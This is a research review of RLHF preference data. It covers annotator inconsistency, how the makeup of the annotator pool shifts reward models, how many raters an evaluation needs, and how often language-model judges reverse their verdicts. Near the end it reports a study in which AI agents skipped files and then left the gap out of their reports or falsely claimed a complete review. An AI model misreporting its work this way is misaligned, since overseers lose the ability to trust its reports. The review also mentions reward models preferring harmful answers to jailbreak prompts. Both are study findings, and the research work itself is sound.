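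*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistency in two larger datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline.

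Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms included planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They set a similarity threshold of 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. By this measure, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

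Neither figure measures how often people change their answer to an identical question. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and people may reasonably give different scores to different responses. In 44 of those 65, the responses also came from the same language model. The researchers looked for these cases only among the inconsistent pairs, so we don't know how many exact repeats people scored consistently. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix reports a rate of 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, using 43,933 pairs instead of 683.

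The PluriHarms figure is based on only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that four of these pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as how much graphic detail the prompt asked for. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Some annotators' inconsistencies are hard to explain. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?" A PluriHarms participant gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

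Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats in PRISM by likely cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference but gave a score anyway. The greeting is one of these.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One participant gave a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
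- Four looked like mistakes in the rating process, such as a score of 47 for a response that merely repeated the user's question.
- One looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. This is partly a result of the method, because when the researchers classified each case, they considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about its content.

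The slider may also make people look less consistent than they would be in direct comparisons. Participants saw up to four responses at the start of a PRISM conversation, so a plain greeting might have scored lower beside a better one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a numerical scale adds some noise within each person's ratings. A reward model trained on comparisons uses only the order of two responses, and a 15-point change in one score doesn't necessarily reverse that order.

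### Does inconsistency change the combined labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how removing the least consistent annotators affects majority labels. To measure consistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They calculated the variance of each person's ratings within a theme and divided it by the variance of an equal number of that person's ratings chosen at random. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across all prompts.

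The researchers simulated panels of five annotators, who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. The paper's main result is that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, but the effect appears smaller in the appendix. There, 17 labels flip when the panels contain only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 flip when they contain only the less consistent half. If the percentage refers to all 150 prompts, 18.6% matches the sum of the two counts, and filtering out inconsistent annotators would by itself flip about 11%.

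Some of these flips could occur with any smaller pool of annotators, especially since so many prompts are borderline. Comparing the result with random halves of the pool would show how many. But the more consistent annotators also rated prompts as systematically more harmful, by 13 points on average, so removing the others pushes labels toward "harmful".

The ratio is less clearly a measure of reliability. Prompts within the same theme often range from harmless to clearly dangerous. An annotator who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe requests about self-harm will therefore have high variance within that theme and may look inconsistent. Filtering could remove some of the most discerning annotators along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators this way would improve a reward model.

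### Noise, differing values or no preference?

Standard reward-model training treats disagreement among annotators as random error that averages out with enough labels. This assumes that annotators would agree on which response is better if they judged carefully.

Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in what people want, and Li and colleagues make a similar case about judgments of harm. If they are right, collecting more labels will give a more accurate estimate of the split but won't remove it.

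Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of the answers annotators give don't reflect a stable preference. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people were asked the same political questions months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. They expect people to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. But without a stable preference, the wording of the question or the order of the options could determine the result.

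A simple example shows why these explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B when asked, and a developer takes the majority vote of three annotators. The chance that A wins is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The chance that a second, independent trio reaches the same verdict is

0.648² + 0.352² = 0.544.

Two groups of three annotators agree 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rises slowly with group size. Two groups of 25 would agree 74% of the time, and two groups of 101 would agree 96%.

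All three explanations can produce this 60–40 split, but they make different predictions about what happens when the developer collects labels again:

| New labels | Noise | Differing values | No stable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three new people | Same majority 54% of the time | Same majority 54% of the time | Same majority 54% of the time, if the wording and order stay the same |
| The same three people | Same majority 54% of the time | Same majority every time | Same majority 54% of the time, if the wording and order stay the same |
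| Thousands of new people | A wins, and is the better response for everyone | A wins, but 40% still prefer B | A wins, but might lose with different wording |

This table assumes that each explanation accounts for all of the disagreement, which is unlikely in practice. It shows that a developer can't distinguish noise from differing values by recruiting new annotators. The developer has to ask the same people the same question again to tell the two apart, and then reword the question to find out whether they had a stable preference.

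Training on majority votes also makes a reward model overconfident. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, as in the earlier chatbot example, the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.41. But A would win 64.8% of majority votes among three annotators, and a model trained on those votes would learn a gap of 0.61. For an 80–20 split, the gap rises from 1.39 to 2.15. Consistent with this, when Zhang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry model on every label instead of the majority, the average probability it gave to its favored response on agreed MultiPref pairs fell from 79% to 67%.

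### What happens when researchers ask again

The best evidence for separating the explanations comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of its two studies, 82 participants saw six of the choices twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers changed the order of the patients and of their characteristics to make the repeats harder to recognize.

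On the three controversial choices, the group split between 53–47 and 72–28. Individuals were much more consistent, giving their own usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. The published averages and standard deviations imply that two answers from the same person would conflict about 20% of the time, and answers from two different people 40% to 50% of the time. These rates would be equal if all the disagreement were noise, and the first would be zero if it all came from fixed differences in values. By this estimate, a little over half of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people, and the rest from people changing their answers.

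Participants rarely changed their minds on easy choices, giving their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three uncontroversial ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, these participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so less when almost every characteristic favored the same patient.

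Some of these changes may have been more than random error. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that a person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely more on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they believed or getting tired. The researchers point out that choices alone can't show which, and that a developer would want to learn from the first kind of change but ignore the second.

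Unstable answers were also harder to predict. Bradley-Terry models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Giving each person their own reward model therefore doesn't solve the problem if that person's preferences keep changing.

The proportions may not carry over to chatbot responses, because comparing those is quite different from choosing between two short lists of facts about patients. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't show how disagreement between annotators compares with annotators' disagreement with themselves, because each participant judged responses based on their own queries and personal memories. MultiPref has the opposite gap, since several people judged each pair but there were no planned repeat judgments by the same person.

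Averages over many judgments can be stable even when individual choices are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human data into random halves and estimated people's preferences among ad placements in each. The halves agreed closely, with reliability scores of 0.966 and 0.975 under two conditions. This supports using the data to measure the group's average preferences. But random error and stable differences in taste would both average out, so the agreement doesn't show which one explains the variation in individual choices. It also can't reveal errors that annotators share.

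If people have lasting differences in values, we might expect to predict those differences from other information about them. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2% of the variance in harm ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits. Traits could never explain all of the variance, because much of it comes from some prompts being far more harmful than others. People may also have stable differences that the questionnaires missed.

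Another test is whether people prefer a language model trained on their own past ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later for a blind comparison. People preferred a model fine-tuned on their own ratings to a generic one, but it did only marginally better than a model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings. The difference may be small because people mostly want the same things, because PRISM had too few ratings per person (about 45 on average), or because people's preferences had changed in the meantime.

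Developers could get much better evidence by repeating a few items during ordinary annotation work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. If several people also judged each repeated pair, developers could compare how often annotators contradict each other with how often they contradict themselves, as is possible with data from the kidney studies.

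## What changes when a different pool of annotators is drawn?

A different pool of annotators can reverse which of two responses a reward model scores higher, even if nobody's preferences change. How often this happens depends on how divided people are, how many annotators the developer recruits and where they come from. Experiments that train models on feedback from different groups have found modest effects, but few measure how much results differ between two random pools from the same group.

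### Two groups, one score

Suppose annotators in group A prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.9, and annotators in group B do so with probability 0.2. If 60% of the pool belongs to group A, a random judgment favors response 1 with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many such judgments learns a reward gap of log(0.62/0.38), or +0.49. If only 40% of the pool belongs to group A, the probability of choosing response 1 is 0.48 and the gap is −0.08, so the reward model scores response 2 higher.

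Chance alone can produce pools this different. Suppose the population is evenly split between groups A and B, so that 55% of all judgments favor response 1, and a developer draws 20 annotators at random who each judge many similar pairs. The pool favors response 2 if it contains eight or fewer members of group A, which happens in 25% of draws. Replacing one member of group A with a member of group B can therefore reverse the pool's preference, since the gap is +0.06 with nine members of group A and −0.08 with eight. Such a swap changes every comparison that person made, whereas stability theory is usually about replacing a single training example.

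The developer could avoid this by recruiting exactly ten people from each group, which always gives a gap of +0.20. But that requires knowing in advance which groups disagree.

### What a single reward does with divided annotators

With two responses, the fitted reward follows the majority of judgments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with more responses, it follows a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The equivalent score for a response is the average chance that a random annotator prefers it to each of the other responses.

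The response with the best recorded win rate gets the highest score because training adjusts each response's score until its predicted average win rate matches the recorded one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score, apart from a small penalty on large scores. Real reward models share weights across responses and are trained on few pairs per prompt, so the result will hold only approximately for them.

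The Borda count reflects the strength of people's preferences only where that strength affects how consistently they choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on the users' comparisons will favor leaving the grants out, even though low-income students need the information far more than the other users mind seeing it.

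The two-group example shows the same effect in numbers. Group A's own log-odds gap is +2.20 and group B's is −1.39. If we treat these gaps as strengths of preference, we can compare their average with the gap that a single reward model learns:

| Share of group A | Judgments favoring response 1 | Gap the reward model learns | Average of individual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | +0.49 | +0.76 |
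| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | +0.05 |

In the last row, the average person's reward is slightly higher for response 1, but the reward model prefers response 2.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average utility if, roughly, people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every response. Careless errors might meet this condition, but disagreement over a response that one group loves and another hates would not.

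Because the Borda count depends on what each response is up against, the choice of responses to compare can also change the result. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, demonstrate this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and note that similar conclusions apply to RLHF. In their example, two equally common types of user assign these rewards:

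| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward. DPO ranks it first when response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives in the data, but ranks response 1 first when that share rises to 4%. Responses 1 and 2 are nearly tied, since users choose response 2 over response 1 only 50.2% of the time. Still, the switch happens with infinite data and no change in the annotators, so it isn't sampling error. A developer who redraws the annotators but always generates responses in the same way would never notice the switch.

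Shirali and colleagues show that if each comparison comes with a second one by the same annotator, a developer can estimate how much rewards vary between annotators and partly correct for it. Many public datasets don't include the annotator IDs this would require.

### Training on feedback from different groups

The largest effect comes from an experiment that changed the annotators' instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each group's choices and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a language model.

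| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The halves also contain different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. But if annotators in a pool interpret vague instructions differently, they could produce a milder version of the same mixture, and the developer would have no record of who followed which interpretation.

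Changing who the annotators are has had smaller effects. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The responses came from a language model without safety training, and all the prompts were about gender.

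The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO. They made a separate version of each model for each demographic group, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
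| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

These differences amount to 3 to 5 percentage points. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Training on every toxicity rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, while training on majority votes lowered it by 0.158. The larger dataset that comes from keeping every rating is probably not the main reason, because averaging the ratings of each response worked nearly as well (0.229).

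It's unclear how well the group differences would hold up with new participants. The p-values come from pooling results across seven models that all learned from the same people's ratings. Because the models agree, the result is probably not a quirk of one architecture, but a sample of unusually strict women would affect all seven. Splitting each group at random and training a separate model on each half would show how large a difference to expect from chance. This test matters because members of the same group often disagreed, with agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

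Each response also had only about three raters, so the two groups in a comparison must have rated partly different responses. The researchers chose which quality to test for each pair of groups after seeing where those groups' ratings differed, which made them more likely to find an effect.

The emotional awareness results also depend on the judge. Conservative and Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, so the groups may apply different standards. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its standard could be closer to one group's than another's. If conservative participants had scored the outputs, the models trained on conservative feedback might have scored higher than those trained on liberal feedback.

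### Does the choice of reward model matter more?

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested how well seven existing reward models match the opinions of different groups. The models scored each possible answer to a set of questions. Yang converted the scores to probabilities and compared them with the proportions of people who gave each answer. On the resulting alignment scale, 1 means a perfect match.

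The choice of reward model had the largest effect on alignment. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset of rated conversations, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for the worst reward model to 0.930 for the best. Within any one model, alignment differed less between demographic groups.

Part of that range may reflect how far apart each model's scores are, rather than which answers it scores higher. Suppose 60% of people choose the first of two answers. A reward model that scores that answer 0.4 points higher than the other gives it a probability of 60%, which matches the public exactly. One that scores it 4 points higher gives it 98%, which is a poor match, although both models score the same answer higher. A reward model that gives answers nearly equal scores can therefore look well aligned with a divided public.

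Ranking groups by how well a reward model matches them avoids some of this problem, because it compares groups within one model. Yang ranked 60 groups this way for each reward model, using questions from American opinion surveys. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 between models. Agreement was much higher for groups defined by income (0.91) or political party (0.83) than for those defined by ethnicity (0.30) or citizenship (0.05).

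Yang's results are compatible with those of Ali and colleagues. The seven reward models differ in their base models, sizes and training data, so choosing a reward model also means choosing whose judgments it learned from. Ali and colleagues held the model fixed and changed the feedback, which is a better test of the effect of drawing new annotators.

The similar rankings do suggest a shared error, since reward models from different developers match some groups consistently better than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found something similar in content moderation, where models from different organizations were consistently far from the judgments of the annotator pool's largest demographic group, which had 169 members. The paper suggests that the bias comes from pretraining. If so, recruiting more annotators from that group might not remove it.

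### How many annotators make a result repeatable?

Researchers have studied this question mainly for evaluations, where people's ratings decide which of two systems is better. The usual tool is a two-level bootstrap, which resamples both the items and the people who rated them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, use this procedure when every person has rated every item:

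1. Draw items at random, with replacement.
2. Draw raters at random, with replacement.
3. Collect the ratings that the drawn raters gave to the drawn items, and recompute the result.
4. Repeat, in their case 1,000 times.

A rater drawn twice counts twice on every item, so an unusually harsh rater affects the whole result. A simpler method draws ratings separately for each item and ignores who gave them. This makes the result look more repeatable than it would be with new raters, as does resampling single comparisons in the earlier chatbot example.

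Pandita and colleagues compared the version that tracks raters with the simpler one that doesn't, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. They simulated one model whose answers followed the human ratings and a worse one with 30% of its answers altered at random, then tested whether they could tell the models apart. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when they tracked raters and 0.019 when they didn't. With 20% of answers altered, 50,000 ratings were too few to tell the models apart when they tracked raters, while the simpler version needed 25,000.

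The gap was larger in a dataset of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept each batch with its raters.

Recommendations on how many people should rate each item vary widely. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that 5 to 10 are too few for many common measures and that up to 100 can be worthwhile. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends one.

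Riley and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese machine translation systems, with three translators for each document. They simulated many smaller studies by choosing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often one study would confirm another. Their measure, Stable Ranking Probability, is the share of pairs of studies in which every significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second.

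This is a demanding standard. If a study finds 20 significant differences and each has an independent 98% chance of being confirmed, all 20 will be confirmed only 67% of the time. The measure also counts a study that finds no significant differences as perfectly stable, but that probably matters little here because some systems differed so much that almost every simulated study detected a difference.

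For a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once was consistently more stable than rating half as many documents twice. Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document helped even more, roughly doubling stability for English–German compared with assigning translations freely. But all the simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators per language pair, so they show more about the effect of dividing work differently within a team than about what would happen with a new team.

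Much of the disagreement between these recommendations disappears once we separate the number of ratings per item from the number of people. Suppose K people each compare two systems on the same N items. The variance of the average difference between the systems is

σ²(items)/N + σ²(people)/K + σ²(remainder)/(N × K),

where σ(items) measures how much the difference varies from item to item, and σ(people) how much it varies from person to person. For a fixed budget of N × K ratings, the variance is lowest when

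K = (σ(people)/σ(items)) × √budget.

The best number of people therefore grows with the budget and with how much people disagree. If σ(people) is a tenth of σ(items), the best number is about 3 for a budget of 1,000 ratings and 10 for a budget of 10,000. If σ(people) is half of σ(items), the numbers are 16 and 50. When one translator rates every system, their strictness or leniency affects all the systems alike and largely cancels out. This makes σ(people) small, which favors fewer ratings per document.

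The formula applies when every annotator rates every item. If a different annotator rates each item, the variance from annotators also shrinks with each added item, and one rating per item is the best way to estimate an average.

One rating per item works badly when the measure depends on the typical opinion about each item. Homan and colleagues' main measure is the distance between a model's average response and the average human rating on each item, averaged over items. Suppose human ratings and model responses to an item both have a standard deviation of 1, model A matches the human average exactly, and model B is off by 0.3. With one rating and one response per item, model A is on average 1.13 from the human rating by chance alone, and model B is 1.15 away. With 100 of each, the distances are 0.11 and 0.30. With 2,500 human ratings in total, the difference between the models is about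 one standard error at one rating per item and about six at 100 ratings per item, even though the second design uses only 25 items.

For a different measure, the share of items on which one model is closer to the human average, Homan and colleagues found that more items helped more than additional ratings. They explain that once one model is clearly closer on an item, small changes in the average don't alter the outcome. The dataset seems to matter too:

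| Study and data | Measure | Best number of ratings per item |
|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues, translations | Average quality | 1 |
| Pandita and colleagues, DICES | Accuracy of the majority label | 40 |
| Pandita and colleagues, DICES | Distance from the human average | 100 |
| Pandita and colleagues, DICES | Share of items won | 100 |
| Pandita and colleagues, batches of comments | Accuracy of the majority label | 1 |
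| Pandita and colleagues, batches of comments | Distance from the human average | 20 |

The figures from Pandita and colleagues are for the smallest budget that reached significance, with raters tracked. The low numbers for the comments may partly reflect how few people had rated each one, since resampling a few people can't show what more raters would have added. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results looked much more like those for the comments.

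Some of the high numbers of ratings per item may be too high for real systems. For DICES, 100 ratings per item on a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only ten conversations. Ten are enough in the simulation because the worse model's errors are spread at random over all the conversations. But a real model might be worse only on medical questions, for example, and a sample of ten conversations could easily include none.

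None of these three studies trained a reward model, so their numbers don't apply directly to reward models. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model is more like estimating an average than measuring distances item by item, which suggests spreading comparisons over many pairs and many annotators. A developer who also wants to identify the pairs people disagree on would need many judgments of each pair.

A larger pool can also make a single reward harder to learn. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested this on simulated robot control tasks by increasing the number of annotators from 10 to 100 with the number of comparisons fixed. Performance fell sharply for one existing method and modestly for two others, while the paper's own method, which combines several specialized networks, was almost unaffected. It is uncertain whether this would happen with language models. If it did, a reward model trained on ten annotators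 might score better than one trained on a hundred while representing fewer people.

### New people or a new population?

So far, "a different pool" has covered both a new random draw from the same population and a draw from another population. A larger pool reduces the first kind of variation but not the second. In the two-group example, these are the chances that the pool favors response 2:

| Annotators drawn | Population evenly split | Population 40% group A |
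|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 60% |
| 100 | 7% | 70% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 97% |

Suppose a reward model is meant for a population in which half the people belong to group A, but the developer recruits annotators from a website where only 40% do. Recruiting more annotators from that website would make the results more repeatable, but they would still be wrong for the intended population. A bootstrap would not reveal this error because it resamples only the annotators already recruited.

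Kirk and colleagues tested both kinds of change with PRISM. They drew small groups of participants, let each group choose the language model it rated highest on average, and measured how much other people liked that choice. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample designed to represent the population. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

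Smaller random groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the American data, 100 men also made worse choices for the population than 100 people drawn from the full sample. But 100 white people made slightly better choices for the population as a whole and worse ones for non-white participants. This may be because white participants agreed with each other more, which made their average less noisy, and were a large enough share of the population that the bias did little harm overall.

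Annotators' age appears to affect model rankings more than their politics or ethnicity. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so chance accounts for some of these differences, but it is less likely to explain why age had about twice the effect of ethnicity.

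Other rankings barely change between groups. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), people often disagreed about how persuasive individual items were, but each demographic group's ranking closely matched the overall one. Agreement was 0.98 for people aged 18 to 30 and 0.96 for those aged 51 to 60. It was only 0.78 for people over 70, but that group was small, so its ranking was noisier. Large groups also tend to match the overall ranking more closely because they contribute more to it.

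If developers know how their pool differs from the population, they can reweight it. Petrova and colleagues did this with census data on age, ethnicity and politics, a method called post-stratification. In the two-group example, a developer whose pool is 60% group A could weight each judgment from group A by 5/6 and each from group B by 5/4. The weighted share favoring response 1 would then be 55%, as in the evenly split population.

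Reweighting corrects only for characteristics the developer has recorded. Since people's traits explained so little of the variance in Li and colleagues' harm ratings, matching a pool to the census could leave most differences of opinion uncorrected. Filtering annotators for quality can also change the population unintentionally. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, for example, the more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the others did.

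Developers also have to decide which population they want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a representative pool, which roughly matches the makeup of the population, from a diverse one, which includes a wide range of people regardless of how common each group is. If group B were 10% of the population, a representative pool would favor response 1 in 83% of judgments, and group B would have almost no influence on the result. A pool with equal numbers from each group would reduce that to 55%, but response 1 would still win. For group B's preference to affect which response users see, the developer would have to go beyond recruiting its members, for example by training separate reward models for the two groups.

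## How repeatable are the verdicts of language-model judges?

A language-model judge that sees the same two responses twice may reverse its verdict in anywhere from about one in a thousand comparisons to more than one in four, depending on the model, its settings and the task. Switching to another model usually changes more verdicts than running the same judge again. A majority vote over many runs removes the random variation but not the biases that every run shares.

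A verdict on the same responses can change for four reasons. The judge's output can vary from run to run, or the evaluator can swap the order of the responses, reword the instructions, or use a different model as the judge. Repeating the same request reveals only the run-to-run variation. If a judge favors whichever response comes first, it will do so on every run, and the evaluator will notice only after swapping the order.

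### Why a judge can vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same request always produces the same verdict.

In practice, the probabilities themselves can change slightly between runs, because hardware rounds numbers as it adds them and the order of addition can affect the total. The same thing can happen when developers retrain a reward model with the same seed. If we round to three significant digits, 1 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 when we add from left to right, but 1.01 when we add the two small numbers first. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally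 probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. Many judges write an explanation before their verdict, so one different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different winner.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists two other likely causes. Some large models send each token through only part of their network, and the part used can depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers also spread requests across different versions of their hardware. Ayyagari could observe only the models' outputs, so the study measures how much verdicts vary but not how much each cause contributes.

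### Running the same judge again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with sampling turned on. One of their tests used 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions for chatbots, and the judges had to pick the better conversation or call a tie. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha:

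α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters when one answer is very common. If 95% of labels are the same, two judges who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree about 90% of the time.

On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B, all well below the conventional threshold of 0.8. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61% of comparisons. For each of the other 39%, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so two runs of Qwen3 disagreed on average at least 26% of the time.

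*The Coin Flip Judge?* had two small OpenAI models each compare two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. It deliberately used close comparisons, in which both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. At the default temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same question. The paper calls this the flip rate, but two randomly chosen runs would disagree somewhat more often, about 14% to 21% of the time if we ignore ties.

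The study also estimated how many runs it takes to recover the majority verdict of all 50:

| Questions | Runs for a 90% chance | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with the most stable verdicts | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with the least stable verdicts | 15 | More than 50 |

The figure of 11 runs is therefore an average, and most questions need far fewer or far more. If a judge chooses response A 80% of the time, the majority of 11 runs will choose A 99% of the time. If it chooses A 60% of the time, the majority will choose A only 75% of the time.

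Ayyagari set the temperature to zero and repeated every comparison ten times. In a pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two smaller Gemini models on 50 questions from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of real user requests. On average, a pair of runs gave different verdicts on 6.4% of questions, but the same model won overall in all ten.

The full study compared ten models with a fixed reference model on all 500 Arena-Hard questions and on 805 questions from another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. The figures were 5.2% and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.13% and 0.24% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These may be underestimates, because Ayyagari didn't prevent the provider from returning stored answers to repeated requests. If the provider did this more often for Haiku, that would explain some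 of the difference. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget available, which could have made it more or less stable.

In the full study too, no model went from beating the reference to losing to it, or the reverse, when the same judge ran again. The flips mostly cancel out over so many questions. A flip rate of 4.9% implies an average variance of at most 0.025 per verdict, so over 500 questions the judge's randomness gives a model's win rate a standard deviation of at most

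√(0.025/500) = 0.7 percentage points.

For a model that wins half its comparisons, drawing a new set of 500 questions would add variation with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, which is more than the judge's randomness adds. That randomness can still reorder models whose win rates are very close.

### Why some tasks give more stable verdicts

Verdicts were much more stable in a study of whether AI agents honestly report their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review large collections of files. When an agent had skipped some files, a judge (Claude Opus 4.8) read its final report and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review. The researchers ran the judge eight times on each of 774 incomplete reviews, and all eight verdicts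 matched for 705 (91%).

To compare this with the other studies, we can convert the results to the rate at which two runs disagree. Some of these figures are estimates from published summaries:

| Study | Judge | Task | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B | Choose the better conversation | At least 26% |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | Choose between two good answers | 14–21% |
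| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Compare an answer with a reference | 5–10% |
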